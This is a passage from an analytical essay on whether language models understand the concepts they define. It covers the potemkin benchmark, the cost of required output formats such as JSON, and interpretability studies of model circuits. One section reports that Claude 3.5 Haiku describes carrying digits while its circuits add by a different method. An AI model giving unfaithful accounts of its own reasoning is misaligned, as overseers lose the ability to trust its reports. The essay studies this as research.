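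Nobody has tested why, but the design of the tests suggests a few reasons. The incoherence test uses simple examples, and a reasoning model can check a pair of words or a small game before offering it. In the self-grading test, the model writes questions to test whether someone understands a concept. A more capable model may write harder questions and hide subtler errors, which would make its own test harder. A careful judge is also more likely to reject a correct answer over a small fault in its reasoning, as the instructions require.

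The divergence also appears outside reasoning models. Gemini, Llama and Qwen2-VL combine fairly low incoherence with the highest self-grading scores, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet show the reverse. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but two measures of the same lack of understanding should correlate positively. At least one of them must depend heavily on something else, such as the difficulty of the questions or a bias towards one verdict.

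### The missing comparison with people

Mancoridis and colleagues define potemkins by comparison with people, but they did not give people the benchmark. They argue that the tasks are easy enough for anyone who understands the concepts, and support this with examples of errors that people would not make. Each example is convincing, but the researchers selected them to make this point. Models failed 40% of the edits, and the examples can't show how many of those a person would also have failed.

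People would probably find the items on psychological biases difficult. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and asked whether each writer showed particular biases. In one post, a 19-year-old says that his girlfriend is secretive about her phone and that he worries he isn't good enough for her. The question is whether he shows naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Two people who fully understand this definition could easily disagree about whether he shows it.

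Three psychologists labelled each case, and the team treated the majority's label as correct. How often individual psychologists disagreed with the majority would have been a useful human baseline, and the team already had the data to calculate it. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the material. It misclassified 41% of the cases about biases but only 9% of those from game theory, where the answers can be calculated.

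The unusual source material does not account for all the errors. Excluding the Reddit posts, the models still misclassified about 27% of the literary examples and 21% of the games, even though economics PhD students wrote the games to be clear cases. People who could define the concepts seem unlikely to do this badly, but the size of the difference is unknown without a measurement of their error rate.

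A more basic objection is that people can memorise definitions too. A student who can recite the 5-7-5 rule but can't count syllables might get the same results as the model in the haiku table. Because the definition of a keystone covers every human interpretation, one such student is enough to show that the definition of a haiku isn't a keystone. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison with chess, where many people know the rules but few can play out several moves in their heads.

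Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a definition is too little to count as a keystone. They ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly to pass. They then counted a concept as understood if the model answered ten further questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples added, which they call a modest gain.

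Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, which someone with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly would meet only 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The share also more than doubled, so the added examples did help to identify the concepts that a model could use. But 0.40 is still low. If the expanded set were a true keystone for models, they should have succeeded far more often after passing it. The objection about memorised definitions therefore weakens the claim that no human could answer in this way, but it does little to weaken the practical warning that a correct definition from these models was not a reliable sign that they could use the concept.

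### Producing what they cannot judge

Two years earlier, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) had reported a related gap between producing good answers and recognising them. It did not ask models to explain concepts, but it did measure people on many of the same tasks. Its hypothesis compares a person and a model that are equally good at generating answers to a task $t$. If $\mathbf{g}$ measures generation and $\mathbf{u}$ measures understanding, then

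$$\mathbf{g}(\text{human}, t) = \mathbf{g}(\text{model}, t) \ \Rightarrow \ \mathbf{u}(\text{human}, t) - \mathbf{u}(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

In other words, the person should understand the answers better than the model does, by some meaningful margin $\epsilon$.

The main experiment used 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as continuing a dialogue, summarising an article and answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people each had to write an answer and, separately, choose the correct one from a list. On 10 datasets, at least one model wrote better answers than people but was worse than them at choosing the correct one. Both models did so on seven.

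The gap grew when the wrong options were harder to reject. In one summarisation task, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the other options were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high.

In another experiment, the models answered questions about text they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. People answered such questions about the models' text more accurately than the models did. The researchers assumed, without testing this, that people would do at least as well on text they had written themselves.

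Part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. Someone writing an answer can choose the easiest acceptable one, but selecting from a list requires rejecting any misleading options it contains. The human comparison partly controls for this, since people faced the same lists. But crowd workers judged whether the written answers were correct, and in a separate comparison they often preferred GPT-4's answers for their length and elegance. If those qualities also influenced their judgements of correctness, the results would overstate the models' lead at writing.

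The potemkin benchmark shows the same gap for psychological biases, where models failed 16% of generation tasks and 35% of classifications, but the opposite for game theory. Generation seems to be harder when it requires solving for particular numbers, and judgement when the cases are subtle or ambiguous. *The Generative AI Paradox* itself cites earlier work in which models found and corrected mistakes in their own output.

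The two studies raise the same problem for the idea that a model has a single interpretation of a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues represent whatever a model knows about a concept as one function, which should apply equally when the model defines the concept, produces examples of it or judges them. If the model's judgments contradict what it produces, no single function describes it. That would be superficial understanding in the sense used here, although a model that applied a single body of knowledge unreliably would give much the same results.

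*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that gave flawless instructions for comparing decimal numbers but could not reliably compare them. It attributes this to separate pathways for knowing about a procedure and carrying it out. The behaviour fits that explanation, but a model with only one pathway could behave the same way if it sometimes made mistakes.

### Newer models and related tests

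Nobody seems to have repeated the potemkin benchmark on the leading models of 2026, and the closest recent tests measure somewhat different things. Several of the errors may well have disappeared.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models infer the rules of invented physical worlds, state them and then rewrite them in a form that could be applied. It ran five trials each with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only 6 of the 15 passed every stage. Most of the failures did not come from a gap between stating the rules and using them. Gemini usually stated the rules wrongly, and GPT-5.5's three failures came from rule sets that were bloated or poorly organised, though each rule was right.

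Claude Opus 4.7 produced the closest match to a potemkin. In two trials, it stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted it in the rewrite. Across all three models, only 11 trials had correct rules at the first stage. That is too few for a reliable rate, but the two cases show that the problem had not disappeared from recent models.

A larger test concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and predict what they will do. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked models three questions about each short story: what a character knows, what the character will do, and whether a given action is reasonable. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed packet of mouldy biscuits. A model might correctly answer that she doesn't know about the mould, then predict that she will put the packet back.

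Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have given about 50%. These errors would give a potemkin rate of 1.42, well above the supposed maximum for a model with no understanding. Llama systematically chose the wrong option, as it would if it predicted behaviour from the facts of the story instead of from what the character knew. This pattern is much like the misconceptions that Mancoridis and colleagues attribute to people.

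*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible causes of such gaps. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unless something prompts it to, or represent the belief internally without connecting it to the choice of an action. Saxena and colleagues tested the effect of giving help at the time of the question. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, and adding a brief round of training on a solved example raised it to 69.7%.

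The improvement suggests that much of the original error came from the model failing to use information it could already supply. It does not show that Llama reasons well about behaviour once reminded, because 63.2% is only 13 points better than guessing. Saxena and colleagues also caution that recovery with help does not prove the model had the knowledge all along.

The gap also varied widely between tests. On a second set of stories it never exceeded 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, which follows beliefs over time, Qwen-2.5-7B did better at applying mental states than at identifying them. Within the first set, help with one use of a belief did not always improve another. Showing Llama a solved example, without further training, raised its accuracy on questions about behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy in judging whether actions were reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

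## Changing the required format while the task stays the same

Saxena and colleagues improved Llama's answers by helping it with the content of the question. A format experiment gives the model the same problem twice without such help, once letting it answer freely and once requiring a fixed format such as JSON. If the model solves the problem in free text but fails in JSON, missing knowledge can't explain the failure. The method could test whether GPT-4o failed to complete the rhyming poem because it had to fill a blank with a single word, rather than because it misunderstood the ABAB rhyme scheme.

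One pair of answers proves little, however. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time will sometimes succeed in free text and fail in JSON by luck alone. Researchers therefore run many problems and compare the totals. The difference is the *format tax*:

$$\text{format tax} = \text{Perf}_{\text{free text}} - \text{Perf}_{\text{required format}}$$

A model that solves 80 of 100 problems in free text and 72 in JSON is 8 percentage points less accurate in JSON. Most of the studies check such differences with McNemar's test, which ignores problems with the same result in both conditions. If the format makes no difference, the remaining problems should split about evenly between those solved only in free text and those solved only in JSON. Chance could explain a split of 10 to 3, since 13 tosses of a fair coin give one at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

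### How software enforces a format

The simplest way to get JSON is to ask for it in the prompt, but the model may not comply. *Constrained decoding* guarantees a valid result by blocking every token that would break a set of formal rules, called a grammar. At each step, the software sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the others so that they again sum to 1:

$$p_{\text{con}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]$$

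Enforcing an output format can produce a wrong answer from a model that usually answers correctly in free text. Suppose a model has to report the weight of a parcel that weighs 5 pounds, or about 2 kilograms. In free text, it begins with "5" 60% of the time and with "2" the other 40%. After "5" it writes "pounds" 90% of the time and "kg" 10% of the time. After "2" it writes "kg" 90% of the time. Now suppose software restricts the output to a number followed by "kg". The software allows both numbers, so it doesn't affect the first token. But after "5" it blocks "pounds", so the model has to write "kg". The model now reports 5 kg 60% of the time, compared with 6% in free text.

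The software checks only whether the next token is allowed, not whether the model is likely to produce an allowed token after it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this myopic. A better method would keep the relative probabilities that the model gives to complete valid answers. In free text, the model writes "5 kg" with probability $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ and "2 kg" with probability $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, so "2 kg" should make up $0.36/0.42$, or 86%, of the valid answers. Sampling exactly this way is impractical for long outputs, so researchers have developed several approximations. All of them assume that blocking tokens causes most of the damage.

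### The early dispute over JSON

*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the debate. It tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on three reasoning tasks: solving school maths problems, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects as people swap them. The models answered in free text, followed a written request for a format, or used a "JSON mode" supplied by the provider. Accuracy generally fell as the format requirements became stricter.

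Part of the drop came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason, so the model answered without a chain of thought. On a task like this, that matters far more than the brackets and quotation marks. But on classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved considerably at choosing among 49 diseases, perhaps because the format restricted it to the listed options.

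In November 2024, .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software, published a rebuttal, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt examined the stored responses and found the comparison unfair. In one condition where Llama 3 8B scored below 10%, the prompt told the model to use "the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. A person with the same instructions couldn't have known what to produce either. When Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran the three tasks, the structured answers scored slightly higher each time: 78% against 77% on the maths problems, 77% against 73% on the last letters and 44% against 41% on the swaps.

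These reruns show that a bad prompt can cause a large drop in accuracy when a format is required, but they are weaker evidence that JSON improves reasoning. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a gain of four points is only about six answers. Both scores also come from a prompt that asked for JSON, one with constrained decoding and one without, so the difference between them shows only the effect of constrained decoding. JSON scored well above Kurt's best unconstrained prose result, 66%, but the two prompts were worded differently, and he warns against comparing results across prompts.

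Tam and colleagues, whose study started the dispute, also tested a later model, GPT-4o mini, with a newer interface that guarantees that the output matches a given *schema*, the list of fields a record must contain. The model scored slightly lower with this interface than in free text on the maths problems (91.7% against 94.6%) and higher on the last letters (86.1% against 83.1%).

### Separating the request from the enforcement

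Lee and colleagues tested whether the harm comes from requesting a format or from blocking tokens. They used six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the tasks included competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The schemas were short, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. A correct answer counted even if the format was faulty, for example if a bracket was missing.

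The tests on open-weight models compared free text with a required format in 144 combinations of model, task, format and decoding method. Requiring a format significantly lowered performance in 72 combinations and significantly raised it in four. If formats had no effect, 144 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about seven significant results, split evenly between gains and losses. Chance could therefore explain the four gains, but not the 72 losses.

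Most of the losses were in maths and the logic puzzles. Only 7 of the 48 comparisons on science questions were significant, but that test has 198 questions, compared with 500 for each of the others, so the same loss is harder to detect. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lost about 7 points on both science and maths when it was asked for JSON.

Asking for a format lowered accuracy more than enforcing it with constrained decoding did. Lee and colleagues ran the same prompt with and without constrained decoding in 72 combinations and found a significant effect in 39. In 36 of these, the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format. The other three showed it only under constrained decoding. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but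 accuracy stayed below the free-text level with or without it. Better decoding methods could therefore recover only a small part of the loss in these models.

GPT-5.4 nano, a commercial model, was an exception. Constrained decoding in XML lowered its maths accuracy by 59 points, while asking for XML without blocking any tokens lowered it by less than 3. Under the constraint, its responses became much shorter, and it sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It had no such trouble with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output had concentrated on that format. Someone who saw only the constrained XML responses might conclude that the model could describe the method but not carry it out, although it solved most of the same problems when no tokens were blocked.

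Response length may help explain why a request for a format can, by itself, turn correct answers into wrong ones. In 71% of the comparisons, the structured response was shorter than the free-text one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the format made a response much shorter or much longer. Lee and colleagues conclude that the request compresses or redirects the model's visible reasoning. This is plausible, but length and difficulty are related, and they did not vary the length of the reasoning separately.

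When a model solves a single problem in free text but fails it in JSON, the failure may be an ordinary lapse. Without constrained decoding, about 24% of the answers that were right in free text were wrong in the required format, yet overall accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%. If these figures cover the same questions, about 15 questions in every 100 went from right to wrong and about 11 went from wrong to right. Lee and colleagues randomly sampled one response per question, so two free-text runs would probably also have differed on many questions.

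### Formats that help

Three of the four commercial models had little or no format tax when the prompt only asked for a format. Averaged over all tasks and formats, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, while Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Four models are too few to show that commercial models generally avoid the tax, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the cause is special training, size or something else.

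Some of the gains were large. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, solved 65.4% of the logic puzzles in free text and 13.5 points more in JSON. Lee and colleagues read 100 cases in which only the structured answer was right and found that most of the free-text failures were real reasoning errors, in which the model chose the wrong person or object. The model seems to have worked through the clues more carefully when it had to fill in a reasoning field.

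Nemotron 3 Nano, an open-weight model from Nvidia, had a different problem in free text. It tended to start the puzzles by drawing a table and filling it in before working through the clues, so early mistakes spread. JSON left no place for the table, and the model reasoned in order instead. A format can change how a model approaches a problem, so free text is not a neutral measure of what the model can do. A model that fails in free text but succeeds in JSON also had the knowledge it needed when it failed.

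### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If asking for a format disturbs the model's reasoning, the request can come after the reasoning. In two-pass generation, the model first answers in free text, and a second query has the answer converted to the required format. Tam and colleagues had tried an early version and found that most of their models scored almost the same as with free text. Llama 3 8B scored slightly lower because it made mistakes during the conversion.

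Lee and colleagues found that two-pass generation significantly improved on single-pass results in 42 of 72 comparisons and made them worse in two. On the maths problems, the six open-weight models scored 5 to 10 points below free text with one pass, but between 1 point below and 3 points above it with two. The second pass also helped with prose. When Qwen3-32B had to write in LaTeX, a judge model scored its writing 6.8 points lower with one pass and 0.5 points lower with two, and removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference.

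The recovery shows that most of the models could still solve these problems, but the second pass did more than reformat their answers. In several cases the final score was well above that of the free-text answer, which conversion alone can't achieve. The second prompt repeated the task alongside the first answer, so the model could correct a mistake or supply a missing answer. OLMo 3 7B did worse on the science questions when it reasoned in a separate passage first (31.8% against 43.3%), possibly because it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before answering. The chance to correct or supply answers probably explains why a second pass then raised its score by about 15 points.

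Letting the model reason in a separate passage within the same response also worked, but less reliably. It significantly improved results in 43 of the 72 comparisons and worsened them in 11. The prompt still asked for the format, but fewer than 3% of the sentences in these passages mentioned anything to do with formatting, and the length of the passages mostly followed the difficulty of the question. This fits the idea that the harm comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time rather than from the instruction itself. For writing tasks, however, separate reasoning did not close the gap.

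### A longer record and harder problems

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much a required format hurts a model's reasoning depends on the model's spare capacity. In Fan's account, tracking the brackets, fields and quotation marks needed for valid JSON competes with the reasoning. A strong model can do both on an easy problem, but a model near its limit can't.

Prompts that ask for JSON are usually also longer and more detailed, which might lower accuracy by itself. Fan therefore added a control prompt that asked for the same content as the JSON prompt, but in ordinary prose. The JSON prompt was about 1,800 characters long and required seven sections. Among other things, the model had to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and role, name likely pitfalls, check each step and describe an alternative method. A third prompt only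 told the model to think step by step. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition maths collection, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On easy school maths, no format made a significant difference to any model's score. On the hard problems, the detailed instructions lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and the switch from prose to JSON appears to have lowered it by another 28. GPT-4o mini's score fell by about 9 points with the detailed instructions and by about another 19 with the switch to JSON.

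Much of Haiku's loss has a simpler cause, the 2,048-token limit on responses, which 49% of its JSON responses hit. The answer came in the last field, so these records usually ended before it. Fan reports no failures in extracting answers, but when the scoring program couldn't read a record, it took the last number in the text, so it could nearly always find something. Of the 49 unfinished responses, 45 counted as wrong.

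When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's accuracy in JSON rose to 84.0%. That is only 4.7 points below its score with the short prompt, and higher than the 80.7% it got with detailed prose under the standard limit. The prose control therefore no longer isolates the effect of JSON itself on Haiku's accuracy. A fair comparison would need a prose run with the longer limit. The evidence that JSON itself lowers accuracy is much stronger for GPT-4o mini, because none of its responses hit the limit and raising it increased the score only from 34% to 36%.

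The result for Sonnet is less secure than it looks in the table. Fan later reran the detailed JSON prompt and got 60% and 63%, while Sonnet's scores with the short prompt and with simpler schemas stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider was running the model. Even if that is the cause, scores fell only with the most demanding format, so the drop is still a format effect, and it shows at least that Sonnet's ability to handle the long schema was not stable.

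### Which part of the format does the damage

Fan also varied the schema while keeping the hard problems the same:

| Model | Free text | Answer only | Reasoning and answer | Approach, steps and answer | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

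These models scored almost as well with a short JSON record that puts the reasoning before the answer as they did in free text, so JSON syntax can't be the main difficulty. GPT-4o's score fell sharply in the answer-only column because that format leaves no room to work the problem out. Adding a single field for reasoning returned its score to the free-text level.

Tool calls can have the same effect. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a tool call, the model wrote only the contents of the call, without any working, and solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text. When it could choose whether to use the tool, it did so on only 8 of 100 problems and solved 57%. An agent that must always respond with a tool call may therefore seem incompetent at a task it could do if it were allowed to write out its working first.

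To test whether the order mattered, Fan had models reason freely and then write the record in a second part of the same response. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. Measured against their free-text scores in the same batch, they recovered about 80% and 87% of the loss:

$$\frac{82.0 - 54.3}{89.0 - 54.3} \approx 0.80 \qquad \frac{56.7 - 37.4}{59.6 - 37.4} \approx 0.87$$

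The later record was also much simpler, with three main fields instead of seven sections. In the test of different schemas, Haiku scored 86.0% with a record of about that size and no separate reasoning phase, so its recovery could come from the simpler record as easily as from the change of order. For GPT-4o mini, which scored only 47.1% with the simpler record, the change of order probably did help. A clean test would keep the full record and change only its position.

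Fan reports a smaller loss of accuracy for a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its score on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. Opus solved 10 problems only in free text and 3 only in JSON, a difference that could reasonably be due to chance ($p = 0.092$). Combining AIME with a set of science questions brings the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 ($p = 0.024$), but Fan chose this combination after seeing the data, and adding a third, much harder test raises the p-value to 0.17. With extended reasoning switched on, Opus reached 94.7% in JSON. The evidence that the strongest models lose accuracy when a format is required is suggestive at best.

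### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that JSON slightly improved Haiku's maths, while Fan found a loss of 36 points. Both used problems from the same collection, but their tests differed in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Required content | Reasoning and answer | Seven detailed sections |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Problems | 500 of mixed difficulty | 100 from the hardest level |
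| Haiku in free text | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Change with a request for JSON | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |

In Fan's results, Haiku scored higher with the two-field record than in free text, even on the hardest problems. Its score also didn't drop on Lee and colleagues' science questions, which were not too easy for it, since it got only 60.1% right in free text. These results are evidence against Fan's suggestion that commercial models seemed immune because the earlier tests were too easy for them.

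The large loss occurred only when the record was long and the limit was low. Haiku did well with the short record, and it lost less than 5 points with the long record and a higher limit. Difficulty probably contributed indirectly, because hard problems need more working, which leaves less room for the other fields. On problems that both models solved, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens in free text, compared with 94 for Sonnet, which helps explain why Haiku ran out of space much more often.

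The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions. One study measured the effect of asking for a short record with ample space for the output. The other mostly measured what happens when a wordy model has to fill in a long form with too little space.

### A study that found almost no effect

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a more reassuring result for GPT-4o, with no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

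The team treated the answer as having two possible causes, the output format and the wording of the instruction, and changed each while holding the other fixed. GPT-4o answered the same questions in free text, JSON, XML and YAML (another plain-text data format). For each format, the prompt gave it different roles. On maths problems, it could be a maths teacher, or a chef who has to treat the problem as a recipe. For each role, the team used McNemar's test to compare free text with one of the formats, then combined the results across roles. They used a similar test to compare the roles within each format. From these results, they concluded that format, instruction, both or neither affected the answers. When both did, they also checked whether format and instruction were statistically linked among answers with the same outcome, which gives five possible causal structures in all.

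The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight datasets and three formats), each counted at two significance thresholds. Format had a significant effect in two of the 24 at the 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about one, and in three at the 10% threshold, where chance would produce two or three. The effects also differed in direction, with YAML raising accuracy on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7% and JSON lowering accuracy at tracking swapped objects from 99.2% to 96.5%.

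Some of these tests could have detected only a large effect of format, so the results don't rule out a smaller one. One dataset had 40 questions, and a rise from 25% to 33% with JSON was not significant. GPT-4o also got about 95% or more right on three of the datasets and only about half of the yes/no questions right on another. A loss of accuracy caused by the format is hard to detect when a model nearly always succeeds or does little better than guessing.

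The study's record had only two fields, with the reasoning before the answer. Its results fit Fan's finding that GPT-4o performed no worse with a record like this. They also fit Yuan and colleagues' finding that the reasoning model o3 was consistently unaffected, while smaller models showed an effect in 7 of 24 cases. A short record with room for reasoning seems to do little harm to the performance of the stronger commercial models, but it can still lower that of small open-weight models.

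### Accuracy and agreement

These studies all score the final answer, and none measured whether it matched the reasoning in the same response. Yuan and colleagues leave the reasoning for later work. A format can lower the score by spoiling the model's reasoning or by making the model enter an answer that contradicts that reasoning. The format tax includes both kinds of error, but only the second is a mismatch.

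Fan reviewed 81 failures in which the model was right in free text but wrong with the full JSON record. Fan attributed 30 to missing reasoning, 22 to arithmetic, 21 to a wrong approach and only 6 to answering too soon. This suggests that the format mostly damaged the reasoning itself, so the format tax is a poor explanation for cases like Claude's errors in the logic test, where every written step was right.

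A format can also change an answer without making it wrong. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) uses prompts with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree", and measures how unusual each answer is in bits, where one more bit means half as common. When the prompts asked for a data format instead of prose, the average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, roughly from an answer that 1 in 3.5 models would give to one that 1 in 3 would give. Only six models changed significantly when considered individually, all towards the most common answers. Measuring accuracy would miss this change because "oak" and "larch" are both correct.

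Format is a more promising explanation when a model explains a concept in one response and uses it in another. The definition usually comes in free prose, while the use may require a single word or label, so a lower score caused by the format would look like a failure to apply the definition. Lee and colleagues found that format requirements lowered open-weight models' scores by about 4 to 6 points on average, which would account for only a small part of the failures on the potemkin benchmark. An answer-only format could account for more, since it lowered GPT-4o's score on hard maths by 39 points, but judging whether two words rhyme takes far less working than solving a competition problem.

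Format can cause failures, but this doesn't show that it caused the mismatches in other studies. To test that, researchers would have to give the same models the same items again and let them reason before answering with a word or label. They would also need to repeat the original version, because some failures would disappear on a second attempt even in the same format. Only the additional improvement would be due to the format, and whether a failure caused by format is a defect of understanding is a separate question.

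## What studies of model internals add

Format experiments can show that a model was able to answer correctly, but not whether its explanation and its output rely on the same knowledge. One store of knowledge applied unreliably can produce the same answers as two separate stores. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to look inside the model to see whether the explanation and the output use the same internal representation, the pattern of numbers that stands for a piece of information while the model processes text.

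The ideal test would change the model's internal representation of a rule and check whether its explanations and outputs both change. Suppose a researcher finds the numbers that encode the syllable count of a haiku's middle line and alters them to stand for eight instead of seven. A model with integrated understanding should then state the rule as 5-8-5, write 5-8-5 poems and reject correct haikus, like the person with the mistaken belief. If only the stated rule changes, the poems must depend on something else. The experiments below cover parts of this test, mostly on simpler material such as arithmetic, grammar and multiple-choice questions.

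### Patching and circuits

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at a single position. Every component reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The total after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

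*Activation patching* shows what a component contributes by swapping its output for the one it produced on a different text. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, illustrate the method with a grammar task, which works roughly like this:

1. The model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and gives a high probability to a plural verb, such as "are".
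2. It reads "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is", and the researcher saves the output of every component.
3. It reads the first text again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the saved one.
4. If the model now leans towards "is", that component carried information about whether the subject was plural.

Researchers can test many components and connections to find a *circuit*, the smallest part of the model that can do the task by itself. To check it, they replace the outputs of everything outside the circuit with the saved ones and see whether the model still behaves as before. They call this match in behavior the circuit's faithfulness, which is different from the faithfulness of an explanation.

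Hanna and colleagues wanted to know whether models separate formal competence, such as grammar, from functional competence, such as reasoning and factual knowledge. They found circuits for five tasks of each kind in five models and compared them in two ways. One was overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If one circuit has 100 connections, another has 150 and they share 25, the overlap is

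$$\frac{25}{100 + 150 - 25} \approx 0.11$$

Two random circuits of these sizes in a model with 3,000 connections would share about five connections, an overlap of 0.02. The other comparison, cross-task faithfulness, measures how well the model does one task with only the circuit for another task left in place.

Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, but so did the circuits for different formal tasks, so low overlap does not show that formal and functional circuits are separate. Cross-task faithfulness did suggest a separation, since circuits of each type did better on other tasks of the same type than on tasks of the other type.

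The same problem would arise in comparing the circuit for defining a haiku with the circuit for writing one. The overlap would probably be low, since writing a poem requires choosing images and words that a definition doesn't. To interpret that result, a researcher would need a baseline, such as the overlap between circuits for two differently worded requests for the definition. Even then, the few connections shared by the defining and writing circuits might include the ones that carry the number of syllables. The researcher would learn more by altering that information and observing both outputs than by counting shared connections.

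### Adding without carrying the one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Given 36 + 59, the model answers 95. When asked how, it describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But in the model's circuits, one path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit from the last digits of the two numbers. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

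Here the explanation and the answer agree, and both are correct, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model didn't carry a one. Nobody could discover this by comparing the explanation with the answer.

The mismatch between Claude's explanation and its actual method matters most to someone like Leyton-Brown and Shoham's examiner, who gives credit for every sum that a stated procedure covers. Carrying, the procedure Claude describes, works for numbers of any length. Claude's actual method combines an estimate with a last digit, which works only if the estimate is accurate to within about five. For a sum of 20 digits, an estimate that good is nearly as hard to get as the answer. An examiner who believed Claude's explanation would therefore give it credit for sums that its actual method might not handle.

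The case is good evidence that Claude's explanation was unfaithful, but weak evidence that its answers and explanations draw on separate stores of knowledge. Claude might still carry the one if it wrote out a long addition column by column, because each written digit would be available to the next step. Tracing the circuit behind the answer also doesn't reveal what the model used to write the explanation.

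Open-weight models don't seem to follow the school method internally either. Llama3-8B, one of the models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the digits separately. In the circuits the study found, attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, where feed-forward networks in the middle and late layers raise the score of the correct answer. The study's title describes this method as a "bag of heuristics". But the study traced only sums that the models got right, so its circuits can't show what causes the wrong answers.

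*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found circuits that each handle one digit of the answer, and tested whether they also handle carrying. The researchers replaced the tens circuit's activity with its activity from another sum, chosen so that the new tens digit should produce a carry. If the tens circuit passed the carry along, an answer of 528 should become 628. The results suggest that the digit circuits work largely independently and a separate mechanism handles carries.

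If so, the model could get a column right and still lose the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) looked for such errors in sums of several numbers. The correct digit in a column is

$$s = (r + c) \bmod 10$$

where $r$ is the sum of the digits in the column and $c$ is the carry from the column to its right. Suppose the digits add up to 14 and the carry is 1, so the digit should be 5, but the model writes 4. The researchers used a probe, a simple program trained to read a quantity from a model's internal numbers. If the probe still finds 14, the most likely error is a missing carry. The internal states behind such errors tended to lie near the boundary between neighbouring digits, as near misses would. This looks like a slip in execution, although finding the right column sum inside a model doesn't prove that the model used it.

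### The split-brain thesis

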